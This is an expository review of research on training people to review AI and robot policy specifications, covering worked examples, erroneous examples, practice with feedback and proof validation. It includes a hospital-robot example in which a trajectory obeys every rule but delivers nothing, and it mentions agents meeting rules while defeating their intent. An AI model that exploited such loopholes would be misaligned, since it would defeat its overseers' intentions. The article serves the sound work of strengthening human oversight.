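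Judging a factual answer differs from reviewing a policy, which is flawed if it permits even one failure. Still, the study suggests that a general reminder to consider the opposite is unlikely to be enough. Policy reviewers probably need to learn to construct a specific case in which the policy fails.

### Training people to find edge cases

Hurley and colleagues propose training people to search for edge cases, situations in which a system meets its requirements but violates the intention behind them. They describe validation as this kind of search. Their own exercise let people approve a specification without looking for a failure. The training could instead teach reviewers to ask, for each condition for winning, how an agent might violate it while obeying every rule, as the participant with the "suicidal" robot did for safety.

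They also suggest testing people whose jobs already involve finding edge cases, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. These people might do better than both the general public and experts in formal methods. A tax lawyer, for example, spends a lot of time on arrangements that obey the wording of a law but defeat its purpose.

Research on software testers is a reason for caution, because testers are also paid to find failures and still run mostly positive tests. Even if lawyers proved to be better reviewers, the cause could be their training, their years of practice or the kind of person who chooses law. Only an experiment that trained some people and not others could show that the skill is teachable.

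Hurley and colleagues' experiment appears to have no published replication, and no version that runs over several sessions. The nearest later work is an online tutor for linear temporal logic, which Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. Learners get repeated practice, with immediate feedback, in matching English sentences with formulas or deciding whether a sequence of events satisfies a formula.

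The tutor creates wrong options from known misconceptions. In one question, whenever a car's engine is on, its headlight will be on then or later. The correct formula is G(engine → F(headlight)). A wrong option leaves out the G, so it applies only if the engine is on at the first step. A learner who chooses it sees a sequence of events that shows the difference between the two formulas. After at least five wrong answers, the tutor also explains the misconception the learner most likely has.

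By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, and 23% of their answers were wrong. The most common misconception was again the unwritten "always", which accounted for 29% of the wrong answers.

Unlike Hurley and colleagues' exercise, the tutor gives feedback on the answer itself and lets the learner practise on many occasions. However, its questions are about the meaning of a formula or a single sequence of events, and the learner never has to approve or reject a policy.

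The tutor's developers have also begun to study whether people improve as they use it. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) models how a learner's chance of answering correctly changes with the number of questions they have already answered, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. The model has no comparison group, and many instructors use the tutor alongside a course, so even a clear improvement could come partly from the teaching.

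## Do worked examples teach people to find errors?

Hurley and colleagues tested an exercise in which reviewers built trajectories themselves. People can also learn a skill by studying worked examples, which are problems shown with their full solutions. *Learning from Examples*, Atkinson, Derry and colleagues' (2000) review of the early research, reprints one about a box with three red balls and two white ones. The problem is to find the chance of drawing a red ball and then a white one, without putting the first back. The solution multiplies 3/5, the chance of drawing red first, by 2/4, the chance of then drawing white, to get 3/10. The learner reads these steps and then usually solves a similar problem alone.

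### Cognitive load theory

People can hold only a few things in mind at once. In the 1980s, the psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory, which explains the benefit of worked examples in terms of this limit. A beginner solving (a + b)/c = d for *a* will often compare the equation with the goal, try a move that might bring it closer, and look at the result. Meanwhile, the beginner has to remember the goal, the current equation and the moves already tried.

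Sweller argued in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) that searching for a solution leaves too little capacity for learning schemas, the patterns experts use to recognise a familiar kind of problem and recall how to solve it. A beginner can therefore solve a problem and learn little from it. Someone who studies a finished solution doesn't have to search, and can pay attention to why the steps work.

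Policy review might present the same difficulty. A reviewer who draws trajectories must keep track of the rules, their time limits and the map, which may leave little attention for noticing what flawed specifications have in common. Hurley and colleagues' experiment cannot confirm this, because it did not compare drawing trajectories with studying finished reviews.

### The algebra experiments of 1985

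Sweller and Cooper reported five experiments in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). The first compared school and university students. The more experienced students were better at recalling equations and at distinguishing equations that looked alike but needed different solutions, which suggests that they had stored more patterns.

The other four experiments tested worked examples for teaching those patterns. Students needed considerably less time to study an example than to solve a conventional problem. Afterwards they solved similar problems faster and made fewer mistakes. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, in the fifth experiment they took roughly half as long and made roughly a fifth as many errors.

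These gains appeared only on problems with the same structure as the examples. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners learn a limited number of narrow patterns, and that general rules may come only with considerable practice on a wider range of problems. An overseer who has studied specifications in which a safety rule expires too early may therefore recognise that flaw elsewhere but miss other kinds.

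### How large is the benefit?

Adler's *Worked Examples* describes a typical experiment, in which one group alternates between studying examples and solving problems while the other only solves problems, and then both groups take a test. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies reported in 43 articles. The participants ranged from primary school pupils to university students.

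The average effect was *g* = 0.48, which puts the average learner who studied worked examples ahead of about 68% of those who did not.

Two of the findings went against common advice. Students gained more from correct examples alone than from incorrect examples alone or a mix of the two. The examples also helped less when they came with self-explanation prompts, such as "Why did they multiply the two probabilities?"

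*A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the analysis, found that effects varied widely around the average. They ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 of 185 were negative. About 94% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Only seven of the 40 articles in that version used incorrect examples, and the type of example made no significant difference. The advantage of correct examples may therefore depend on a handful of studies.

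*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) covers only erroneous examples, which are worked solutions containing a mistake for the learner to find or explain. Across 177 effect sizes from 42 papers, the average effect was 0.136. An effect of that size would put the average learner ahead of about 55% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected with no effect. The gain was larger when learners received an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves.

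| | Barbieri and colleagues | Alemdag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Mostly correct | Erroneous |
| Compared with | Solving problems | Correct examples or solving problems |
| Effect sizes | 181 | 177 |
| Average effect, *g* | 0.48 | 0.136 |
| Role of explanation | Prompts reduced the benefit | Prompts or supplied explanations increased it |

The averages are not directly comparable, because Alemdag and colleagues included some comparisons between erroneous examples and correct ones, which are already an effective way to teach. Suppose the effect of erroneous examples was 0.3 relative to problem-solving but −0.1 relative to correct examples. If both comparisons were equally common, the average would be only 0.1.

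Some individual studies found no clear benefit. *Support for Struggling Students in Algebra* (2026), from the US government's What Works Clearinghouse, reviews a classroom trial in which students, most of them in eighth grade, worked through four worksheets on systems of equations. Those who only solved problems averaged 50.3 on the test, and those who also studied correct examples averaged 47.9. The review lists two averages for incorrect examples, 48.3 and 55.3, in separate entries. None of these averages differed significantly from that of the problem-solving group. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, by Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues, reports a null result for undergraduates using an online fraction tutor.

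### Why the two analyses disagree about explanation

One likely reason is that a learner can follow and reuse a correct solution without putting the reasons into words, so a prompt to explain it may add effort without adding much understanding. But a learner who never works out why a solution is wrong may learn only that it is wrong, or may even remember the mistake as the right method.

*Evoking Learning by Examples through Reducing Misconceptions and Highlighting Procedures* (Barbieri and Silla, 2023) found some support for this in algebra. Students who studied incorrect examples based their explanations of the procedures more on principles than students who studied other examples did. In the statistical analysis, this difference accounted for their better problem-solving.

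The two unexpected findings of Barbieri and colleagues may also be linked. *Learning from errors?*, a paper on teaching statistics to Chinese medical students, describes prompts as a normal part of an erroneous example. If most studies of incorrect examples used prompts, weak results from either one could make the other look less effective.

Alemdag and colleagues found a benefit from explanations that the lesson supplied as well as from prompts, so their result does not show that learners have to produce the explanation themselves, either.

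Both findings come from comparing studies that used explanations with studies that did not, and these may differ in other ways, such as student age or topic difficulty. A better test would give prompts to a randomly chosen group of learners, using correct and erroneous examples of the same problems. A single prompt is also a much weaker intervention than teaching people how to explain a text to themselves, which researchers have tried with mathematical proofs.

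For now, it is sensible to tell overseers why a review failed rather than rely on them to work it out. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a University of Maine at Presque Isle summary of a 2025 review by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer, similarly recommends pairing errors with strong prompts, feedback on why the error occurred, or both.

### Most tests measured solving, not finding errors

Most of this research did not measure how well people find flaws in someone else's work. Clerjuste and colleagues note that most studies in their analysis scored the percentage of correct answers, and that only three articles reported problem-solving errors, all made by the learners themselves.

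In much of the research on erroneous examples, learners find mistakes as part of the lesson but aren't tested on finding them. *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples: Can this foster learning outcomes?* (Große and Renkl, 2007) looked at learning outcomes in probability. In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, Durkin (2009) randomly assigned 74 pupils to compare either an incorrect example with a correct one or two correct examples. The first group learned correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. This is evidence for showing correct and incorrect examples side by side, but the gains were in knowledge of decimals.

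*Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of 208 middle school students learning decimals. One group had to identify, explain and correct a fictional student's mistakes, while the other solved equivalent problems with feedback. The first group did better on a delayed test and at "judging answer correctness", which meant judging their own answers. According to The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors*, these students judged more accurately how well they were doing on the tests. That could help an overseer decide when to ask for a second opinion, but the study did not test whether the students got better at catching other people's mistakes.

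In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021) gave 128 students code examples with or without errors in its form and with or without errors in its logic. They scored how accurately students found and corrected errors, but treated this accuracy as a possible explanation for how much students learned, not as the skill they were trying to teach.

The most relevant positive result comes from software design. The survey *Example-Based Learning in Software Engineering Education* (2025) covers seven studies that used erroneous examples. In one line of this work, researchers catalogued common faults in class diagrams, which show a program's parts and how they relate. Teaching with erroneous examples significantly improved students' ability to identify errors in these diagrams.

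Checking a class diagram resembles reviewing a specification, because a reviewer can do it before anyone builds the system. It is easier than reviewing a policy in one respect, since students have a catalogue of faults to look for, while a policy may fail in a situation that nobody has listed. Students who have just studied the catalogue may raise more false alarms about sound diagrams.

A larger experiment found no advantage from evaluating flawed work. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) studied 220 students on a university algorithms course. For the hardest exercise in each of six assignments, half the students solved the problem, while the others asked ChatGPT for a solution and had to find and explain any errors in it. The two groups swapped roles halfway through the course.

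The two groups had almost identical exam results. On the midterm, students who had evaluated AI solutions averaged 60.7 out of 101, and those who had solved problems averaged 61.8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from about 5 points worse to 3 points better for the evaluators, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The exams tested problem solving, so they did not measure whether the evaluators had become better at evaluating.

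The design would also have made that hard to measure. Dickey and colleagues deliberately chose problems that ChatGPT consistently failed to solve completely and correctly. A student who expected an error every time would nearly always have been right, but still had to locate and explain it.

### Erroneous examples of a robot's behaviour

Narayan's (2025) thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, applied this method to AI policies. Participants learned how two simulated agents behaved on a grid. One was a taxi that delivered a package while weighing the penalty for extra steps against the penalty for driving through mud. The other could ride a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step. Participants had to infer how large these penalties were from demonstrations.

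Between demonstrations, a control group predicted the agent's route on new maps. A second group predicted the route and explained the prediction. A third group saw a wrong route, explained why it was wrong, and then gave and explained the right one. All three groups received feedback when they answered incorrectly. The wrong routes were mistakes that people in an earlier study had often made, such as cutting through mud because they underestimated the penalty for crossing it.

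The 39 participants took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 of them took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The groups did not differ significantly on either test. The average number of correct routes rose between the tests in the two groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but the groups' changes did not differ significantly (p = 0.59), and only eight to twelve people remained in each group.

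The first test had about 13 people per group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation between two groups. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the 0.136 that Alemdag and colleagues found would take about 850 people per group. The experiment therefore cannot show that erroneous examples are useless for teaching policies.

Most people who wrote explanations reasoned about what the agent gained and lost on each route. They tended to predict routes better than people who mainly copied earlier demonstrations. Some participants wrote very short or even nonsensical explanations, which is a practical weakness of prompting people to explain.

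The test measured whether people could predict the policy, not whether they could judge it. Prediction is useful to an overseer, who can hardly object to behaviour they don't anticipate. But someone could correctly predict that the taxi will avoid mud without considering whether its detour goes through a playground.

### A worked example of policy review

No published study appears to have tested worked examples for validating specifications. Such training could include the following example. At each step, a hospital robot can move one square along a corridor or stand still. The ward is on square 0, the robot starts on square 3, and the pharmacy is on square 6. The robot collects medicine whenever it reaches the pharmacy and unloads it on reaching the ward. It succeeds if it delivers medicine to the ward by step 20.

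The specification is:

F[0,10] (at the pharmacy) **and** F[0,20] (at the ward)

A skilled reviewer might work through it like this:

1. Write down what success requires. The robot must visit the pharmacy and then reach the ward by step 20.
2. Find the rule that enforces each part. One rule forces a visit to the pharmacy and the other forces a visit to the ward, but neither says which visit comes first.
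3. Name the assumption to attack, which is that the robot will go to the pharmacy before the ward.
4. Build a trajectory that breaks the assumption while obeying both rules.

| Step | Position | Medicine | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Square 3 | Not collected | The robot has met neither rule yet |
| 3 | Square 0, the ward | Not collected | The robot meets the ward rule |
| 9 | Square 6, the pharmacy | On the robot | The robot meets the pharmacy rule, one step before its deadline |
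| 20 | Square 6, the pharmacy | Still on the robot | The robot has obeyed both rules but delivered nothing |

The specification is invalid because it permits the robot to visit the ward empty-handed, collect the medicine and then wait at the pharmacy.

The learner then sees a specification that looks almost the same:

F[0,10] (at the pharmacy **and** F[0,10] (at the ward))

The second "eventually" is now inside the first one's brackets, so its ten steps count from a visit to the pharmacy. The same attack fails because a robot that goes to the ward first must still return there after collecting the medicine. In every permitted trajectory, the robot is at the pharmacy by step 10 and reaches the ward at most ten steps later, so the medicine arrives by step 20. The reviewer also checks that the specification permits at least one trajectory. The robot can reach the pharmacy at step 3 and the ward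 at step 9, so the specification is valid.

Learners who saw only flawed specifications might learn to reject everything, so they need to see a correct version too. Comparing the two also draws learners' attention to the order of the visits, because the places and the overall deadline are the same in both.

This is a *correct* worked example, even though the first specification is flawed, because the review reaches the right verdict for the right reason. An erroneous example would show a reviewer who draws the direct trip, sees the medicine arrive at step 9 and approves the specification. The learner would have to explain what the reviewer overlooked. If the findings from mathematics carry over, training should rely mainly on correct reviews and explain the mistake in any failed review it includes.

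The review starts with the conditions for success because a reader who starts with the rules may accept the explanation they suggest. *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts* offers some support for this order. Most of the stronger students in that study tried to write their own solution before checking the one they were given, while most of the average students read the given solution straight away and were easily led by it. The stronger students may have done better for other reasons.

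The layout of worked examples can also matter. Atkinson and colleagues describe geometry experiments by Tarmizi and Sweller in which students had to move back and forth between a diagram and a separate explanation. These worked examples were no better than conventional problems, and students who used them took longer to solve the test problems. When the researchers put the explanation inside the diagram, the examples worked better than conventional problems. Training for policy review should therefore show the map, the trajectory and the relevant rule together, as the table above does for the robot's position and the rules.

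Later exercises could each contain several flaws. *Why and How to Implement Worked Examples in Upper Division Theoretical Physics* (2023) recommends planting two to four errors in a solution so that students keep searching after they find the first. A reviewer who stops at the first losing trajectory may send a specification back to the engineers without noticing its other flaws.

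## What does practice with feedback add?

A worked example of policy review shows the learner which assumption to test. For the hospital robot, it was the order of the two visits. Reviewers facing a new policy have to recall a suitable check on their own and choose it over other checks, such as looking for a safety rule that expires too early. They also need to know how far to trust their verdict. People who only read solutions never commit to a verdict, so they can't find out how often they are wrong when they feel sure.

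Practice with feedback should train all three skills. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so a well-calibrated reviewer who feels 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. The participants in Hurley and colleagues' experiment were poorly calibrated.

### Recalling instead of rereading

Retrieval practice means trying to recall something from memory, usually by answering questions, instead of reading it again. *The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2024) reports an experiment with 26,258 family doctors and trainees who were taking a self-assessment. Some of them saw six of their earlier questions again, once or twice over the following quarters. Questions that a participant had answered wrongly but confidently were the most likely to be repeated. A control group got no repeats.

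At the end of this period, the doctors who had repeats answered 58% correctly, compared with 43% for the control group. More than a year later, everyone answered rewritten versions of the questions, and the scores were 58% and 52%. The advantage shrank from 15 points to 6, though the new wording, the passage of time, or both could be responsible.

Because the control group did not reread the material, some of the benefit may have come from seeing it more often. *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018) avoids this problem by combining 122 experiments in which the comparison group saw the material again without a test. Retrieval practice still helped on questions that differed from the practice ones, with an average *d* of 0.40. Medical diagnosis was among the areas where it helped most.

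Practice helped least with, among other things, material that people had studied but never practised recalling. When Pan and Rickard adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the expected benefit often vanished unless conditions were favourable, for example because the new question had the same answer as the practice question. If a course explains ten kinds of flaw but sets exercises on only five, its designers should therefore not count on the exercises to improve detection of the other five.

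### Spacing and mixing

Spacing means spreading learning over several sessions. In *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, Monteiro, Melvin and colleagues (2017) taught medical students to read electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Some students took the course in one session of three and a half hours, and others in three weekly sessions of the same total length. On tests straight after each part, the weekly students averaged 52% and the single-session students 42%. On a later test with new tracings, the averages were 34% and 24%.

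These scores are low, but students had to choose among 19 diagnoses, so guessing would have scored about 5%. Only 51 of the original 80 students took the later test. Fatigue may also explain part of the immediate gap, which was clearest in the last part of the course. *Randomized controlled trial comparing the effectiveness of mass and spaced learning*, a trial of surgical training, found no overall difference between the groups during the training sessions, but the spaced group did better a month later.

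Mixing, or interleaving, means switching between kinds of case instead of finishing one kind before starting the next. Someone reading a block of specifications whose safety rules all expire too early knows what to look for in the next one, but in a mixed set they have to work out what to look for each time.

Evidence conflicts on whether mixing diagnoses during practice helps, even for the same skill at the same university. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Hatala, Brooks and Norman (2003) gave 66 students a two-hour session on ECGs with the same 12 practice tracings, either mixed or grouped by diagnosis. Students who practised with mixed tracings averaged 47% on six new ones, compared with 30% for the other students. Hatala and colleagues acknowledge that they did not strictly randomise the students. They also encouraged the students with mixed tracings to compare diagnoses, which alone could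 have improved their scores.

Monteiro and colleagues varied both mixing and spacing, and found no immediate difference. Students who had practised on mixed tracings did worse on the later test, scoring 24% against 34%. They suggest that mixing may work only once learners have mastered the basics. Their course also covered many more diagnoses than the earlier one. *Optimizing self-organized study orders* reports a large benefit from mixing (*d* = 1.05) in an easier task, telling painting styles apart.

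Overseers could reasonably practise detecting each kind of flaw separately at first and mix them later, but neither ECG experiment tested that sequence.

### A term of active learning and a single session

The best-known evidence for learning by doing comes from whole university courses. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies that compared active learning with traditional lectures. In the 158 studies with test scores, active learning raised scores by 0.47 standard deviations. In the other 67, which reported failure rates, 33.8% of students failed under lecturing and 21.8% under active learning. The effect on scores was similar, at 0.51 standard deviations, in the 16 comparisons with randomised or crossover designs.

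Critics objected that Freeman and colleagues' definition of active learning was too broad. It covered anything from occasional quiz questions to courses without lectures. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures*, a later analysis of one specific method, found a smaller effect on achievement (0.29) but almost the same reduction in failures.

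Freeman and colleagues included only regularly scheduled undergraduate courses, in which students return to the material for weeks and study between classes, so we shouldn't expect an effect of 0.47 from an afternoon's training. They lacked the data to relate the amount of active learning to its effect, so we can't estimate the effect of one session from their analysis. The instructors had also volunteered to teach this way, and may have been unusually skilled or enthusiastic.

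Freeman and colleagues compared active learning with lectures, whereas everyone in Hurley and colleagues' experiment, including the control group, had practised on validation problems before the test. Hurley and colleagues' null result is therefore compatible with a real benefit from a longer course, but the university results are only weak evidence that such a course would work for policy review.

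### What feedback should contain

Suppose a reviewer draws the hospital robot's direct trip to the pharmacy and back, and wrongly approves the specification. Feedback could take several forms:

| Kind of feedback | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| On an intermediate step only | The trajectory obeys the specification |
| Right or wrong | The verdict is wrong |
| Explanation of the error | The verdict is wrong, because neither rule makes the robot visit the pharmacy before the ward |

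Hurley and colleagues' checked group received only feedback on an intermediate step.

Telling reviewers whether their verdicts were right helps, but it can also reward bad reasoning. A reviewer who rejects a specification because it looks complicated will sometimes be right, and will then trust complexity as a warning sign. Corral and Carpenter (2024), in *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, warn that lucky answers can strengthen a wrong idea.

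Their six experiments used a task somewhat like policy review. Participants read descriptions of imaginary studies, on subjects from medicine to food tasting, and learned to judge whether each was a true experiment. A study is not a true experiment if, for example, its groups differ in something besides the factor being studied. Participants then judged new studies and answered questions about what was wrong with them or how to fix them. Those who had received explanations generally did better than those who saw only the correct answers.

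Corral and Carpenter also found evidence against practice. People who judged each case before seeing the answer did no better on later tests, up to a week afterwards, than people who read the same cases with the answers attached. This may be because participants were learning a single concept and always knew which question to ask, so they had little need to choose among checks.

The benefit of explanations is easy to miss if the test repeats the practice questions. Butler, Godbole and Marsh (2012), in *Explanation feedback is better than correct answer feedback*, point out that most earlier studies used such tests and found that explanations helped little more than giving the correct answer. They report that the advantage appears when people have to apply what they learned to new questions.

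More detailed feedback does not help with every skill. In *Dual learning systems in talker identification*, listeners learning to recognise people by their voices were slightly more accurate at first with fuller feedback, but no better on new recordings. This result may not apply to finding flaws in specifications, because such a flaw can usually be stated in a sentence, whereas few people can describe what makes a voice recognisable.

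Learners can sometimes improve without feedback. *Does providing the correct diagnosis as feedback after self-explanation* (Chamberland, Setrakian and colleagues, 2019) reports that medical students have improved their diagnostic reasoning by explaining cases to themselves, and that the evidence on adding feedback to this exercise conflicts. But those students could check their explanations against medical knowledge they already had. Policy reviewers who do not realise that they are overlooking losing trajectories have less information for checking their own judgements.

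### Learning to diagnose lung cancer with AI

An AI system could supply some of the guidance a human teacher gives. *Tool and Tutor* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two field experiments with 576 medical novices, who judged whether spots on lung scans were cancerous.

In the first experiment, 336 students attended a lecture and then watched a 25-minute recorded lesson on ten real cases. For half of them, the lesson included an AI system's annotations, which outlined each suspicious spot and gave its measurements and an estimated chance of cancer. All the students then judged 30 new scans, and half of each group could see the AI's annotations on these scans.

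| | No AI during the test | AI during the test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the lesson | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| AI in the lesson | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The left-hand column shows what students could do alone. Seeing the AI's annotations in the lesson raised their accuracy by 3.2 points, or about one more scan read correctly in every 30. These students raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers than students from the ordinary lesson. An overseer who changed in the same way would approve more flawed policies, even though their overall accuracy improved.

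Among students working with the AI's help, those who had taken the AI lesson did best. He et al. report how often students rejected the AI's correct and incorrect advice. Combined with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that the AI was right on about 25 of the 30 scans, or 83%, so even the best group did slightly worse than the AI would have done alone. The AI lesson made students more likely to accept the AI's correct advice, but they rejected about two-thirds of its incorrect advice whichever lesson they had taken.

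The second experiment, with 240 novices, came closer to testing practice. Students who had the AI's help on the first 15 scans got 87.7% of the last 15 right without it, compared with 77.8% for a control group, a gain of one or two scans. Working with the AI seems to have taught them something they could use alone, at least for the rest of the same set of cases. The experiment does not show how long the gain lasts.

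He and colleagues' main measure also accounted for confidence. Students rated their confidence from 1 to 10, gained that many points for a right answer and lost as many for a wrong one. This is a poor way to teach calibration, because it rewards exaggeration. A student who is 60% sure can expect to gain 2 points by claiming a confidence of 10, but only 0.4 by claiming 2. Training for overseers should instead use a rule that gives them the best expected score when they report their true confidence, such as a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if it was wrong).

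### Practice cases need known answers

The lung scans made good test material because doctors had established the correct diagnoses independently of the AI. Laboratory examination after surgery confirmed the cancers, and three years of follow-up without significant change confirmed that the other spots were harmless. He and colleagues point out that an AI prediction is not verified feedback, and learners who treat it as the answer may learn its mistakes.

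In a simple game, designers can state exactly what counts as winning and prove whether a specification is valid. They can't do this for a hospital robot or a loan system, because nobody has fully written down what people want. Designers of a training course must therefore either plant flaws in policies they believe to be sound or collect policies that have failed in use.

*Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation* explains that medical educators use the term deliberate practice for repeated practice with feedback until the trainee reaches a required standard. Training overseers this way would require many cases, because each case is of limited use to a reviewer who has already attempted it and may remember the answer.

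Planting flaws can produce many practice cases with little effort, but reviewers may learn the habits of whoever plants them. Suppose a designer always creates a flaw by shortening a safety rule, such as from G[0,30] to G[0,10]. Reviewers will soon learn to look for a time limit that ends early. They could get every case right in practice and in a final test by the same designer, and still approve the hospital robot's specification, where the problem is the order of the visits. Neither right-or-wrong feedback nor a good explanation of each planted flaw would reveal this gap in their training.

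Past failures avoid this problem, but they include only flaws that somebody noticed, and reviewers may recognise a well-known case. Policies labelled sound may also be flawed, because a policy that has worked for three years may still fail in a situation that has not yet come up. A reviewer who finds such a flaw during practice will hear that it was a false alarm, and may stop looking for flaws of that kind.

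Several precautions could make planted cases more useful. Designers could also make harmless changes to the sound policies, so that reviewers cannot identify the flawed ones by signs of editing. Different people could plant the flaws for practice and for the final test, and the test could include some real failures that are new to the reviewers. The proportion of flawed cases also matters. Half of the lung scans in the first experiment showed cancer. If only one real policy in ten is flawed, reviewers who have practised on an even mix like that may reject too many sound ones.

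## Can people be taught to check proofs, specifications and code?

Practice cases are easier to find in mathematics than in policy review because mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof is valid. However, *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (Inglis and Alcock, 2012) found that research mathematicians sometimes appear to disagree about the validity of even short proofs.

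Checking a proof is also similar to reviewing a specification. In both, the reader has a few precise statements that may each look reasonable, and has to notice when together they don't guarantee the result.

Education researchers distinguish proof comprehension, which means understanding a proof the reader knows is correct, from proof validation, which means judging whether an argument is a correct proof. Despite its name, proof validation partly resembles what engineers call verification, because the theorem already states exactly what the argument must establish. An overseer reviewing a policy needs skill in validation more than in comprehension.

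### How well students check proofs

Consider the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3, where n is a positive whole number. Here is a tidied version of one student's attempt to prove it:

Suppose n² is a multiple of 3. Then n = 3m for some whole number m. So n² = 9m² = 3(3m²), which is a multiple of 3.

The algebra is correct, but the second sentence assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The rest shows only that if n is a multiple of 3, then n² is too, which is the converse of the theorem.

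Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, showed eight university students this attempt and three others. One of the four was a valid proof. The students were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each judged all four attempts several times during an interview of about an hour.

| | First judgement | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed arguments rejected | 10 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
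| Flawed arguments accepted | 8 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Unsure about a flawed argument | 6 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Valid proof accepted | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Correct judgements rose from 46% to 81%, but this overstates the improvement, because students could answer "unsure" at first and had to decide at the end. The number of flawed arguments they accepted fell only from eight to six. Rejecting everything would have scored 75%, because three of the four arguments were flawed. Still, all eight students accepted the valid proof at the end, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

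The interviewer, who also taught their course, asked and answered questions without revealing which arguments were valid. One student at first thought the argument above was a proof. The interviewer asked whether it was good enough and whether she had finished. She then noticed that it never showed that n was a multiple of 3. Selden and Selden credit such exchanges with most of the improvement. However, their study had no control group, and the students also had time to reread the arguments. An overseer working alone would have to learn to ask themselves such questions.

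Other students have done no better. Weber's *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* reports an earlier study by Alcock and Weber in which thirteen mathematics students judged a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a sound mathematical reason. Counting only their verdicts would have overstated the number who found the flaw by a factor of three.

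Some kinds of error are much harder to notice than others. Sommerhoff, Ufer and Kollar (2016), in *Proof validation aspects and cognitive student prerequisites in undergraduate mathematics*, asked 66 students to judge four attempts to prove a single statement about whole numbers:

| Attempted proof | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Valid | 81.8% |
| Generalises from examples | 86.4% |
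| Contains a step that does not follow | 45.5% |
| Has a faulty overall structure | 22.7% |

The invalid step was the claim that a³ + 3a² + 2a must be a multiple of 3 because its coefficients, 1, 3 and 2, add up to 6. Some students spotted a weakness in an argument and still marked it correct. A second test two days later, with a different statement, gave a similar pattern.

The low score for faulty structure is worrying for policy review. A reader can find a bad step by checking one line, but has to compare the whole argument with the theorem to find a structural fault. The flaw in the hospital robot's specification was also structural, because no single rule was wrong.

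Sommerhoff and colleagues also found that students who understood the mathematical concepts better, or were more aware of their own thinking, judged proofs more accurately. General problem-solving skill and knowledge of mathematical procedures had no significant relationship with accuracy. These are correlations, but they suggest that practice in constructing proofs, which is how universities mostly teach the subject, may not be the best way to train people to check them.

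### Teaching students to explain each line

Students may miss errors because they can't follow the logic, or because they don't read carefully enough to use the logic they know. The second problem would be easier to fix. Inglis and Alcock found that beginning students spent a larger share of their time than mathematicians on surface features of an argument, and looked back and forth between lines less often. Time alone does not seem to explain the difference. Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study judged all four of the Seldens' arguments in under ten minutes, while one of the Seldens' students spent 15 minutes on the first and got it wrong.

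In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), Hodds, Alcock and Inglis trained students to read proofs by self-explanation, which means explaining to themselves why each step follows. The training took 15 to 20 minutes and was given first as computer slides and later as a paper booklet. Students were told to identify the main idea in each line and explain the line using earlier lines or their own knowledge. Before moving on, they were to ask themselves whether they understood the idea, why the proof used it, and how it connected to the rest. They then saw a proof with sample explanations and practised on another proof without feedback.

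In the first experiment, 76 mathematics students at Loughborough University in England worked through either this training or a passage on the history of right-angled triangles. They then read a proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 3, commented aloud on each line, and answered 14 questions about it. Trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28, compared with 14.2 for the others. The effect was large (*d* = 0.95) and remained after the researchers adjusted for reading time.

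The comments help explain the difference. Trained students gave an average of 11.5 real explanations, compared with 5.8 for untrained students. Trained students also made fewer remarks that only reported whether they understood, such as "OK, this makes sense".

The second experiment tested whether training changed how students read when they did not have to speak. An eye tracker recorded 28 students reading one proof before the training, or the history passage for the control group, and another afterwards. On the second proof, trained students looked at each point for longer, an average of 301 milliseconds compared with 276, which psychologists take as a sign of greater mental effort. They also moved between lines more often, as mathematicians do. They scored 7.6 out of 10 on the questions, compared with 5.6 for the control group, although the groups' reading times did not differ significantly.

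The third experiment took place in ordinary calculus lectures. Of the 107 first-year students whose results counted, about half spent 15 minutes on the booklet while the rest read advice on time management. Everyone then read a proof and answered questions about it. Twenty days later, without further training, they did the same with another proof.

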